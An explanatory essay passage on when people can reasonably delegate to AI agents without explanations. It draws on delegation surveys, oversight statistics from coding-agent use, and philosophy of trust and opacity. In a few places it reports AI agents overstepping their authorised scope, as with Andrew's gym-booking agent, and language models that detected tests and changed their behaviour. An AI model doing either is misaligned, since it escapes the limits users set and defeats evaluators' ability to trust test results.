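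One argument for fixed rules is that reasons need interpretation. Two agents could disagree about whether it is fair to the other members to join three waiting lists and drop out of two an hour before class, so Andrew couldn't know in advance what his would do. With a rule, he can predict the agent's behaviour, and anyone can tell afterwards whether the agent broke it. A rule also makes it harder to talk the agent into an exception. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges these advantages and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

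A model may or may not follow a rule in its instructions. Ignoring explicit instructions accounted for 13 per cent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, more than any other category except continuing without making progress. A permission is different because other software enforces it. If the gym's server had let only the owner of a reservation cancel it, the agent's understanding of Andrew would not have mattered for that step.

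Enforced limits therefore suit actions that are serious, hard to undo and easy to specify in advance, while reasons are more useful for the many smaller choices nobody lists. But limits also block exceptions the person would have wanted. If Andrew's wife asked him to give up her place in a class, an agent barred from changing other people's bookings couldn't do this for him.

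## Why do people hand tasks to AI, and how closely do they check the work?

People usually delegate because the delegate can do something they can't, or because it saves them time. Andrew might as well have watched the gym's waiting list himself if he had needed to spell out every rule and reason before his agent could act. Economists call the person who hands over a decision the *principal*, and the one who takes it on the *agent*. The agent knows more about the decision but may want something slightly different.

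### When the delegate knows more

Suppose a café owner orders milk every evening without knowing how much she will need the next day. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 litres, which the standard model rescales to a number between 0 and 1. Her loss is the square of the gap between her order and what she needs, so an error of 20 litres is four times as bad as an error of 10. With no information, her best order is always 50 litres, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

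Suppose her dairy offers her a program that predicts her needs exactly. The dairy earns money on every litre, so the program always orders too much by b, and her loss is b². If b is 0.2, she loses 0.04 and should let the program order. If b is 0.3, she loses 0.09, slightly more than if she ordered 50 litres every time. She breaks even when b is about 0.29.

A program with exactly her goal but no forecast would also order 50 litres every day, leaving her loss at 0.083. The dairy's program is useful because it has information she lacks. If she had the same information, delegating could save her time but couldn't improve the order. In this model, having the same goal as the program matters much more to her than having the same information.

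It also helps to know how far the program's goal differs from hers. Suppose she thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Her average loss from delegating is then 0.08, only slightly lower than from ordering blind. If she knew b, she would delegate only when it was 0, and her average loss would fall to about 0.042, even if she learned nothing about how the program forecasts.

She could also let the program choose any amount up to a limit. For a bias b of up to 0.5, the best limit is 1 − b, which brings her average loss down to b² − 4b³/3.

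| Program's bias | Loss if it decides freely | Best limit | Loss with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 90 litres | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 80 litres | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 70 litres | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 50 litres | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3 and a limit of 70 litres, the program orders 70 litres whenever she needs between 40 and 100. On those days the order is sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but it is right on average. A limit can therefore make it worth delegating to a program that she shouldn't trust without one.

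In the model, the delegate is never wrong about the facts and has the same bias every day. The gym agent did not fit this description, because it pursued Andrew's goal well until it did one thing he would never have allowed.

### What people say they would hand over

People weigh more than expected losses when they decide what to delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 framework by Lubars and Tan that explains willingness to delegate by four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. The café owner might keep choosing the cakes herself because she enjoys it, even if a program would choose better. Lubars and Tan found that people strongly preferred to lead with a machine's help rather than give it full control. Of the four factors, trust correlated most closely with what people wanted to delegate.

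In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent read nine short scenarios, each from a different area of life, and chose how much of the task an AI should do, assuming it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51. Personal finance divided people: 19 per cent of answers were "none" and 17 per cent were "the entire amount".

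Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. When respondents rated their trust in the AI one point higher on a five-point scale, their desire to delegate the task rose by about 0.47 points, other things being equal. They also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. But they gave all these answers in one sitting, so someone who liked the idea of delegating a task may have rated the AI as more trustworthy for that reason.

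Privacy concerns did not predict people's answers once the researchers took the other factors into account. Privacy may still matter to them. People who worry about what an AI will do with their bank details may report less trust in it, and holding trust constant would then hide much of the effect of privacy.

Companies that sell AI agents also publish consumer surveys, and the figures differ so widely partly because "willing to delegate" can mean almost anything. Wheeler and colleagues' answers could support four very different headlines:

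| What counts as willing to delegate | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any part of the task | 84% |
| At least a moderate amount | 66% |
| A lot or all of it | 41% |
| All of it | 15% |

Survey results also depend on the task. In the same survey, 25 per cent of answers about communication were for complete automation, compared with 10 per cent of those about mental health. A question about letting an agent "do your shopping" may also not specify whether the agent can pay without asking. A vendor can choose the task, the wording and the people it asks, and has a commercial reason to prefer a high number. Such surveys are therefore weak evidence of what people want, and even weaker evidence of what they would do.

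Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task. They conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work but want to keep some involvement or the final say. However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or control in only 9 per cent of the usable answers. The question was open-ended, so those who didn't mention these things may not have thought of them.

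Many people choose to check an AI's work when a survey offers that option. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people, mostly computing students in Milan, seven short videos each. Participants answered a question about the order of events, saw an answer presented as an AI's and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Then they chose what they would do if they wanted a similar video summarised.

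| Trust rating | Reject the AI's help | Use it and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (175 cases) | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 (153 cases) | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 (64 cases) | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Even at the highest level of trust, participants usually chose to check the AI's work. However, they never had to carry out the checks, so choosing this option took no extra effort. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust did not rise in the same way. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether familiarity, tiredness or something else made participants more willing.

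### Given the choice

Dizon and colleagues recorded what 73 students did when given 16 small jobs on a website, such as creating a post, looking up a role's permissions and deleting a user. One group had only the usual menus and forms. A second group also had an AI assistant that could do the jobs on request, and a third had the assistant and was told to use it as much as possible.

The number of messages students sent the assistant did not differ by a statistically significant amount between types of job. They sent an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion and 0.25 for each update, although the researchers had expected them to keep the riskier jobs for themselves. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in messages. Some students hardly used the assistant, even in the group told to rely on it.

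The assistant did not save students a measurable amount of time. Jobs took an average of about 47 seconds in the group told to rely on it and 48 seconds in the group without it. It reduced effort more clearly, with an average of 5.7 clicks instead of 10.0.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, where people's answers varied a good deal with the task. But the website jobs were much more alike than booking a trip and coping with emotional distress, so the task had less chance to affect the results. The students also had little reason to fear a deletion, because the website existed only for the experiment. Counting messages is also a rough measure of delegation, since a person may need one message to hand over one job and three for another.

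Dizon and colleagues suggest that some people are generally more willing than others to trust machines. They didn't measure trust, so the students may equally have differed in how much they liked typing requests or how easily they navigated the menus.

### A good email, sent too soon

People can regret delegating a task even when they think the agent did it well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use "delegation regret" to mean the dissatisfaction people feel when an agent does something they would not have authorised. In the study, 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw, the platform behind Andrew's agent, for five tasks: searching files for a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

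| | Emailing the professor | Checking the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Success (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| "Ask me before acting" (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 2.40 |

The researchers classed the assignment as the highest-stakes task, but students were much more anxious about the email. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. An email reaches someone else and can't be taken back, whereas the agent only recommended which version of the assignment to submit, so the student could still check. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

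The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the distrust may have been about quality. The written task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. In that case at least, the agent followed its instructions but violated the student's unstated expectation of seeing the final text first. Andrew's problem also came from this kind of gap in shared understanding.

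The students also objected to smaller surprises. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do. Nobody ruled out using it again, but nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

As with the café owner's limit, the agent acts freely up to a certain point and the person decides beyond it. In a survey of 64 students before the experiment, only 6 per cent preferred full delegation and 5 per cent full manual control. The rest of the evidence comes from ratings after a 45-minute session in which the agent used a test email account. These ratings don't show whether students who sent dozens of emails a week through an agent would keep reading every preview.

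### Records of everyday use

Companies that run agents can see how people use them over months. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's AI-powered browser. *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary of their paper, reports that they drew on hundreds of millions of anonymous interactions, and that productivity and learning made up 57 per cent of requests to the agent. Over time, users moved from media and travel towards topics that require more thought. This fits with the survey respondents' readiness to hand over travel tasks, since people may start with tasks they are comfortable delegating and later hand over others. But Comet's early users, 28 per cent of whom worked in digital technology, probably differ from the survey's respondents.

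Such records are better evidence of what people delegate than of how closely they check the work. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet runs without stopping for approval after a user starts it, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. A Comet user may therefore approve nothing along the way because of the product's design rather than because they trust it.

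Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

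Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something needs redirecting. The Decoder views the same figures less favourably, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions does not necessarily mean that people supervise the agent more closely. Someone who approves each action can stop one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. As people switch approvals off, interruptions would therefore rise even if people supervised the agent less overall. Some interruptions are also not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those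 shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about 3 per cent of turns.

The two groups differ in more than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People whom the agent had let down badly were less likely to reach that number, so part of the apparent growth in trust may come from people who doubted the agent and stopped using it.

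### Better-placed trust, or less attention?

People may approve fewer actions because they have learned where the agent is reliable, or because they are tired of checking. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often people intervene when the agent is wrong and how often they intervene when it is right. Anthropic's usage study doesn't report those rates.

It does offer some indirect support for the first explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled, while people went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, people could reasonably intervene less. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users of the company's tools.

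Software is also comparatively easy to check, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A programmer who approves nothing along the way can still run the finished program, so she may be postponing her checks rather than skipping them. Someone who lets an agent negotiate with her landlord can't put off checking in this way.

Anthropic found that businesses building their own agents on its models supervised complex work less closely than simple work. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This may be because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one, or because experienced users give agents the complex tasks. In Claude Code, the agent made up for some of the difference by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex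 tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of those actions were probably harmless. The rejected plans suggest that people do check the agent's work when a decision seems worth their time.

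The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Because the command was deliberately wrong, approving it could not be a sign of well-placed trust.

People at work may pay more attention than these testers did. The testers used a prepared environment and had no code of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline over a session. And Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, the result is so low that it is hard to treat an approved request as evidence that anyone read it.

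Experienced users may be checking plans and finished work rather than single commands, which would be a sensible use of their time. The usage records can't show whether they notice the mistakes that matter. A person who stops approving each command because the last thousand were harmless has learned something about the agent, but she won't be checking if a dangerous command comes up, and it may look much like the harmless ones.

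### Keeping one's distance

Some people delegate tasks they would rather not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. People were less honest when a machine reported for them than when they reported the numbers themselves. They cheated most when they could give the machine a broad goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, instead of an explicit rule.

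A likely explanation is that a broad goal lets people benefit from a lie without having to tell it. A landlord who would never invent a rival tenant to push up the rent might still tell an agent to "get the best price you can" and not ask how it did so. The café owner put up with her program's bias to get its forecast, but the landlord may find an agent more useful because it will tell lies he wouldn't.

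This also gives him a reason not to check. If he reads the messages and finds the invented tenant, he has to withdraw the claim or accept that he is lying, whereas leaving them unread lets him tell himself he only asked for a good price. In the usage records, his session would look the same as that of someone who left the agent alone because she had come to trust it.

The students who emailed a professor were in nearly the opposite position. The message would have gone out in their names, so they could expect the professor to hold them responsible for every word, and they wanted to read it first. People may check most carefully when they expect to be blamed for a mistake, which is not always when the mistake would do the most harm.

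## When is it reasonable to delegate without an explanation?

It can be reasonable to delegate without an explanation when there is good evidence that the system is reliable. A passenger can board a train without asking how the signals work because there is plenty of evidence that the railway is safe. Trust based on results is called extrinsic trust, and most people rely on it when they use most machines.

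Even when such evidence is enough for the person who delegates, other people may still deserve an explanation. A landlord could have good grounds for using a program to screen tenants, but a rejected applicant could still want to know why.

### Depending on what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it. He could find the evidence for one such belief, but not for all of them. He thinks the belief is still rational because he has good reasons to think that experts have good reasons for it, even though he may be unable to repeat, judge or even understand their research.

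Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on her symptoms and diagnoses herself will usually do worse than her doctor. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

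A layperson can still reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks these doubts matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument. Someone who can't inspect an AI system likewise has reason to ask who built it and what they gain from its answers, as with the dairy's program that always ordered too much milk.

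Hardwig holds that a chain of deference must end with somebody who has the evidence. The comparison with experts fails here, because when a neural network predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, there may be nobody who knows what the prediction is based on. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen considers this kind of opacity alongside the literature on how scientists depend on one another.

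But the chain could end with somebody who has tested the network and can say how often it is right, even if nobody can say why it made this prediction. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop this answer for computer simulations, which run through more steps than any human could check. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine means the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine is no guide to the next one.

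On the standard version of this view, the machine only has to *be* reliable, and its owner needs no reason to think so. That doesn't help someone deciding whether to delegate, who has to go by the evidence she has. Durán and Formanek therefore also expect researchers to give reasons for relying on the methods that vouch for a simulation. They discuss four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
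- robustness analysis, which tests whether quite different models give the same result
- the past successes and failures of similar techniques
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

Agreement between models can mislead. In one example, researchers gave two quite different epidemic simulations exactly the same starting conditions, so agreement between them could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. The *Royal Majesty*'s instruments agreed for a similar reason.

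Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding how it relieves pain, and after half a century of using lithium they were still unsure why it steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. A hospital may therefore harm its patients if it rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic programs because nobody can explain it.

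However, the history of medicine supports this conclusion most strongly for programs that doctors have already tried on similar patients and compared with the usual care. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large enough difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug caused it. A test of a diagnostic program on old records shows only that its answers matched the known ones, and patients may not do better when doctors use it. Unlike aspirin, which remains the same substance, a program also changes when its developers update it.

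*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the reliability argument to medicine and concludes that doctors can have reason to trust an AI's results without transparency. But according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, it also warns that having good reason to believe a result may not justify acting on it. For example, a patient whose scan shows no cancer may believe the result, because such scans are right 95% of the time, and still reasonably want a biopsy.

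### When the record no longer applies

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true of the patients in its data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the treatment that kept those patients alive, and the network's good record would no longer have applied.

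Someone who knew why these patients survived could have foreseen the danger. The main objection to relying on a track record alone is that it predicts future performance only while the relevant conditions stay the same, and it doesn't show which conditions those are.

Defenders of unexplained systems reply that the network correctly predicted what its data recorded, which was who dies under the usual care. They argue that hospitals should use a system only for the decisions on which somebody has tested it. This is good advice, but it takes some causal knowledge to notice that a new use involves a different decision. A busy administrator might describe both the tested and the untested use as "assessing pneumonia risk".

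A system that has performed well in one place may also not do so in another. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for diagnosing and treating cancer. It had some success in the United States, though many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul would still have needed its own evidence before relying on the program.

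Durán also argues that even an excellent record can be worthless. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network is reliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about crime supports inferring criminality from a face.

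Durán defends trust without transparency, so it is a considerable concession to expect the network's categories to fit what experts know about the subject. Someone must therefore understand the task, even if the system itself remains opaque. The person who delegates can leave this to others, but needs some reason to think they have done it.

Monitoring the results could replace some of this understanding. If a hospital keeps counting the program's mistakes, it will notice a change even without knowing the cause. But monitoring works only after mistakes have happened, and only if somebody finds out about them. In the pneumonia case, the warning would have been deaths among people sent home. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the first mistakes are very harmful or take a long time to appear.

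Another objection is that people may not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that in high-stakes decisions, interpretable models, which people can read and follow, may do as well as opaque ones. If she is right, a hospital should ask for a comparison with an interpretable model before it accepts an opaque one.

Interpretable models aren't always better. In the pneumonia case, the researchers preferred more transparent models whose treatment of asthma they could correct, but these models were less accurate. Being able to read a model can also create false confidence. A hospital that learns its model links a negative cocaine test with readmission still doesn't know how to prevent readmissions. For many tasks given to AI agents, such as writing a program or answering an email, there is no small, readable model to use instead.

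A third worry is that trust can stop people from making the checks that would reveal a failure. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust in which one stops asking whether a thing can do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without question. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* seem to have trusted their satellite receiver in this way.

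The same attitude also makes the rope useful, since nobody could climb while doubting it at every move. The climber can avoid the danger by inspecting the rope before she sets off, and then not think about it until she is down. Someone who delegates to an AI system can likewise decide in advance when to check it, instead of waiting until she feels doubtful.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

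Human decisions are often opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence of this and suggests that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. That explanation would fit the skin-cancer experiments, in which people overrated their understanding of doctors more than their understanding of algorithms.

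Researchers whose work is described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, argue that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. The magazine adds that this depends on the algorithm really being more accurate, which somebody has to show for each use.

By contrast, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

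Several differences between people and programs might justify requiring an explanation only from programs. People know from their own experience roughly when another person will make mistakes, for instance when she is tired or new to the job. That experience doesn't help them predict the mistakes of a program that dates portraits well but airliners badly. Copies of one program also make the same mistakes everywhere, while a thousand clerks make different ones. Unlike a program, a clerk can also lose her job over her mistakes.

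But most of these are reasons to *test* algorithms more than people, and algorithms are easier to test. A hospital can run a program on ten thousand old scans in an afternoon, but no radiologist would agree to read that many for a test. If a program makes strange mistakes, or the same mistake everywhere, a test like this is more likely to reveal them than an explanation is. An explanation from the program also doesn't make anyone answerable for it.

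The argument from human opacity is also incomplete. People trust a surgeon for more than the reasons she gives. She has passed examinations, colleagues see her work, and a patient can complain to a regulator or sue. If an AI system has none of these safeguards, the opacity of both doesn't justify trusting them equally. A single standard would require comparable evidence and responsibility from both, and explanations would be only one part of it.

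### What a check is worth

Even a system with a good record makes some mistakes, so the person who delegates has to decide whether to look for them. Suppose a bookkeeper lets a program match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay them. Each correct payment earns her 10, and each wrong one costs her 100. Checking an invoice costs 2, catches 80 per cent of mistakes and never raises a false alarm. When she catches a mistake, she loses only the cost of the check.

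At 95 per cent accuracy, delegating without checks is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 per invoice. If she checks, only a fifth of the mistakes get through, so delegating is worth 9.5 − 1 − 2 = 6.5.

| Program's accuracy | Value without checks | Value with every invoice checked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 97.5% | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

In general, a check is worth making when

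cost of the check < chance of a mistake × share of mistakes it catches × cost of a mistake

With these figures, she should check every invoice if the program's accuracy is below 97.5 per cent and none if it is higher. The threshold would rise to 99.75 per cent if a mistake cost 1,000 and fall to 75 per cent if it cost 10.

The bookkeeper must also allow for uncertainty about the program's accuracy. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is 99 per cent accurate and a 20 per cent chance that it is only 90 per cent accurate. On average, she should expect mistakes on 2.8 per cent of invoices, so checking is barely worthwhile, even though the program is probably accurate enough to leave alone. Checking also helps her find out how accurate the program is, which is a reason to check a new system more closely than an old one.

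The program's accuracy can fall later without her noticing. If it dropped to 90 per cent, she could go on losing an average of 1 per invoice while believing that she was gaining 8.9. She could guard against this by checking one invoice in ten at random, which would lower her average gain only from 8.9 to 8.78 while the program stays 99 per cent accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, these checks would turn up a mistake about once in every 125 invoices, instead of once in 1,250.

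The bookkeeper may catch fewer than 80 per cent of mistakes. In Anthropic's coding study, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a plainly dangerous command. If she caught mistakes at that rate, checking would be worthwhile only when the program was less than about 85 per cent accurate, and a program that poor would lose her money with or without checks. She would do better to look for a different kind of check.

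An explanation can be valuable here if it makes checking cheaper or more effective. Suppose she can choose between an opaque program that is right 98 per cent of the time and an interpretable one that is right 97 per cent of the time. Reading the interpretable program's reasons costs her 1 and catches 95 per cent of its mistakes. That program is then worth 8.55 per invoice, while the opaque one is worth 7.8 without checks and 7.4 with them. If the reasons didn't help her catch mistakes, the interpretable program would be worth only 6.7. Reasons can fail to help in this way. The people who saw how a model calculated apartment prices corrected its large mistake less than those who didn't.

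### Five conditions and four cases

The arguments and the arithmetic suggest that delegating without an explanation is reasonable to the extent that:

1. the system has a good record on cases like this one, measured by what the person cares about
2. the conditions behind that record still hold
3. a mistake would do limited harm, and she could undo it
4. she would find out about a mistake in time to do something about it
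5. someone answers for the result and can correct or stop the system

The last condition matters because she can't find most faults herself. Someone who will bear the consequences of a failure has a reason to look for faults on her behalf.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, include similar features among those that should shape how people delegate. They think people can delegate a task without trusting whoever does it if the outcome is easy to verify. They ask for stricter limits on actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than on those that can, such as drafting one. They also note that monitoring an AI closely on a critical task may cost so much that giving the task to a person is cheaper.

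Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another, as four familiar kinds of system show.

| | Calculator | Spam filter | Diagnostic aid | Agent that can make payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant record | Almost perfect | Good | Only if tested on similar patients | Thin for new tasks |
| Stable conditions | Yes | No, spammers adapt | Until scanners or patients change | Often not |
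| Limited, reversible harm | Depends on the sum | Yes, if it keeps what it blocks | Often not | Only with enforced limits |
| Noticeable mistakes | Large ones | Some | Often too late | If the owner reads her statements |
| Someone answerable | The user | The mail provider, in part | Doctor and hospital | Often unclear |

A nurse can reasonably rely on a calculator to work out a dose without knowing how it works, because the calculator itself almost never goes wrong. This is true even though a wrong answer could kill a patient and she might not notice a small error. She is much more likely to press a wrong key, so she should check what she typed. If she mistypes once in 200 sums and a check catches 80 per cent of these slips, checking is worthwhile whenever the harm from a slip would be more than 250 times the trouble of checking.

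A spam filter works in constantly changing conditions because spammers keep trying to get past it. Its user sees the spam that gets through, but not the real messages it blocks unless she looks for them. This matters little as long as the filter puts blocked messages in a folder, where she can check for an expected reply that hasn't come. If it deleted them immediately, the same accuracy might not be good enough. The folder is more useful to her than an explanation of each decision would be.

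For a diagnostic aid, several of the conditions for delegating without an explanation are in doubt. A new scanner may change the images, and a missed tumour may not come to light for a year. A doctor can reasonably use such a program as a second opinion without an explanation, once the hospital has tested it on its own patients and arranged to follow them up. Letting it send patients home by itself would require much stronger evidence, ideally a trial in which patients did at least as well as under usual care. The program should also be compared with the care that is actually available, and where there is no radiologist, it may be the best option a patient has.

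An *agent with access to payments* is the weakest case for delegating without an explanation. It may never have done the present task before, and the websites it uses can change overnight or be designed to deceive it. Its owner can reduce the risk without understanding the agent any better. Her bank can limit the harm by letting the agent pay only suppliers on a list, and can give her time to notice a mistake by holding each payment for a day. Using the bookkeeper's figures, if a cap reduces the cost of a mistake from 1,000 to 100, the owner can stop checking once the agent is 97.5 per cent accurate, rather than 99.75 per cent.

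### Good at the task, but outside its limits

Suppose a developer tests a new agent and finds that it does its tasks very well but doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The developer would have good reason not to release it, however skilled it is. A calculator can't exceed its authority, so its owner only needs to know whether its answers are right. The owner of an agent also needs to know what else it may do while producing a good result.

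A record of finished tasks doesn't show whether an agent also did something its user never authorised. If someone had scored Andrew's agent only on whether it moved him up the gym's waiting list, it would have passed. Suppose the bookkeeper's program becomes an agent that handles 99 per cent of invoices correctly, but on one in 1,000 it also does something she never authorised, at a cost of 10,000. That costs her an average of 10 per invoice, which turns her gain of 8.9 into a loss of 1.1. She could watch the agent handle several hundred invoices without seeing this happen.

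Greater skill can make the problem worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways round an obstacle. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that giving an assistant more autonomy increases the potential for accidents when people give it poor instructions or it misinterprets good ones. Improving an agent's success rate therefore does not necessarily make it safer to leave unsupervised.

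Testing an agent's conduct is harder than testing its accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled studies in which language models detected that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Asking the agent for its reasons would not settle the matter, since the reasons it gives may not be what led to its actions. A complete record of its actions, kept by software it can't alter, would be better evidence.

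Few users could run such tests, so they depend on the developer to run them and act on the results, much as Hardwig's layperson depends on an expert. Like the layperson, they have reason to ask what the party they depend on stands to gain. The developer would lose sales by holding back a model that failed. A user who never hears of a failed test can't tell whether the developer found nothing wrong or found a problem and released the model anyway.

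## When do the people affected by a delegated decision deserve an explanation?

A bank may have good reason to rely on a credit score that nobody can explain, if it has tested the score on thousands of past loans. Suppose the score is right about 95 applicants in 100, and the bank refuses a loan to one applicant, Nadia. She can't know from that record whether the score is right about her. She didn't choose the score and can't inspect its record, but she goes without the loan if it is wrong.

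### Acting on one's own behalf

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for rating teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that such people have a right to an explanation because they need one for "informed self-advocacy". She means the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules.

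Nadia might do this in three ways. She could object to a rule that counts against people who move house often, change what she does so that she qualifies next time, or get the bank to correct a mistake in her records. She can't do any of these if she has to guess why the bank refused her.

Vredenburgh sets three conditions for a right. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks the interest is important enough when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Credit affects whether people can study or buy a home, so Nadia can't realistically avoid lenders, even if she could live without a loan in principle. A café wouldn't owe her an explanation for refusing her a loyalty card.

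The second condition needs more argument, because people can sometimes challenge a decision with evidence of unfairness alone. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't recognise such evidence. Someone who loses a job offer over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know why the employer used the score, as well as that it did.

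These grounds apply whether or not a computer made the decision, so an office with secret rules would also owe Nadia an explanation.

Other philosophers disagree. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several possible meanings of "right to an explanation" and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right.

### Four things the bank might owe

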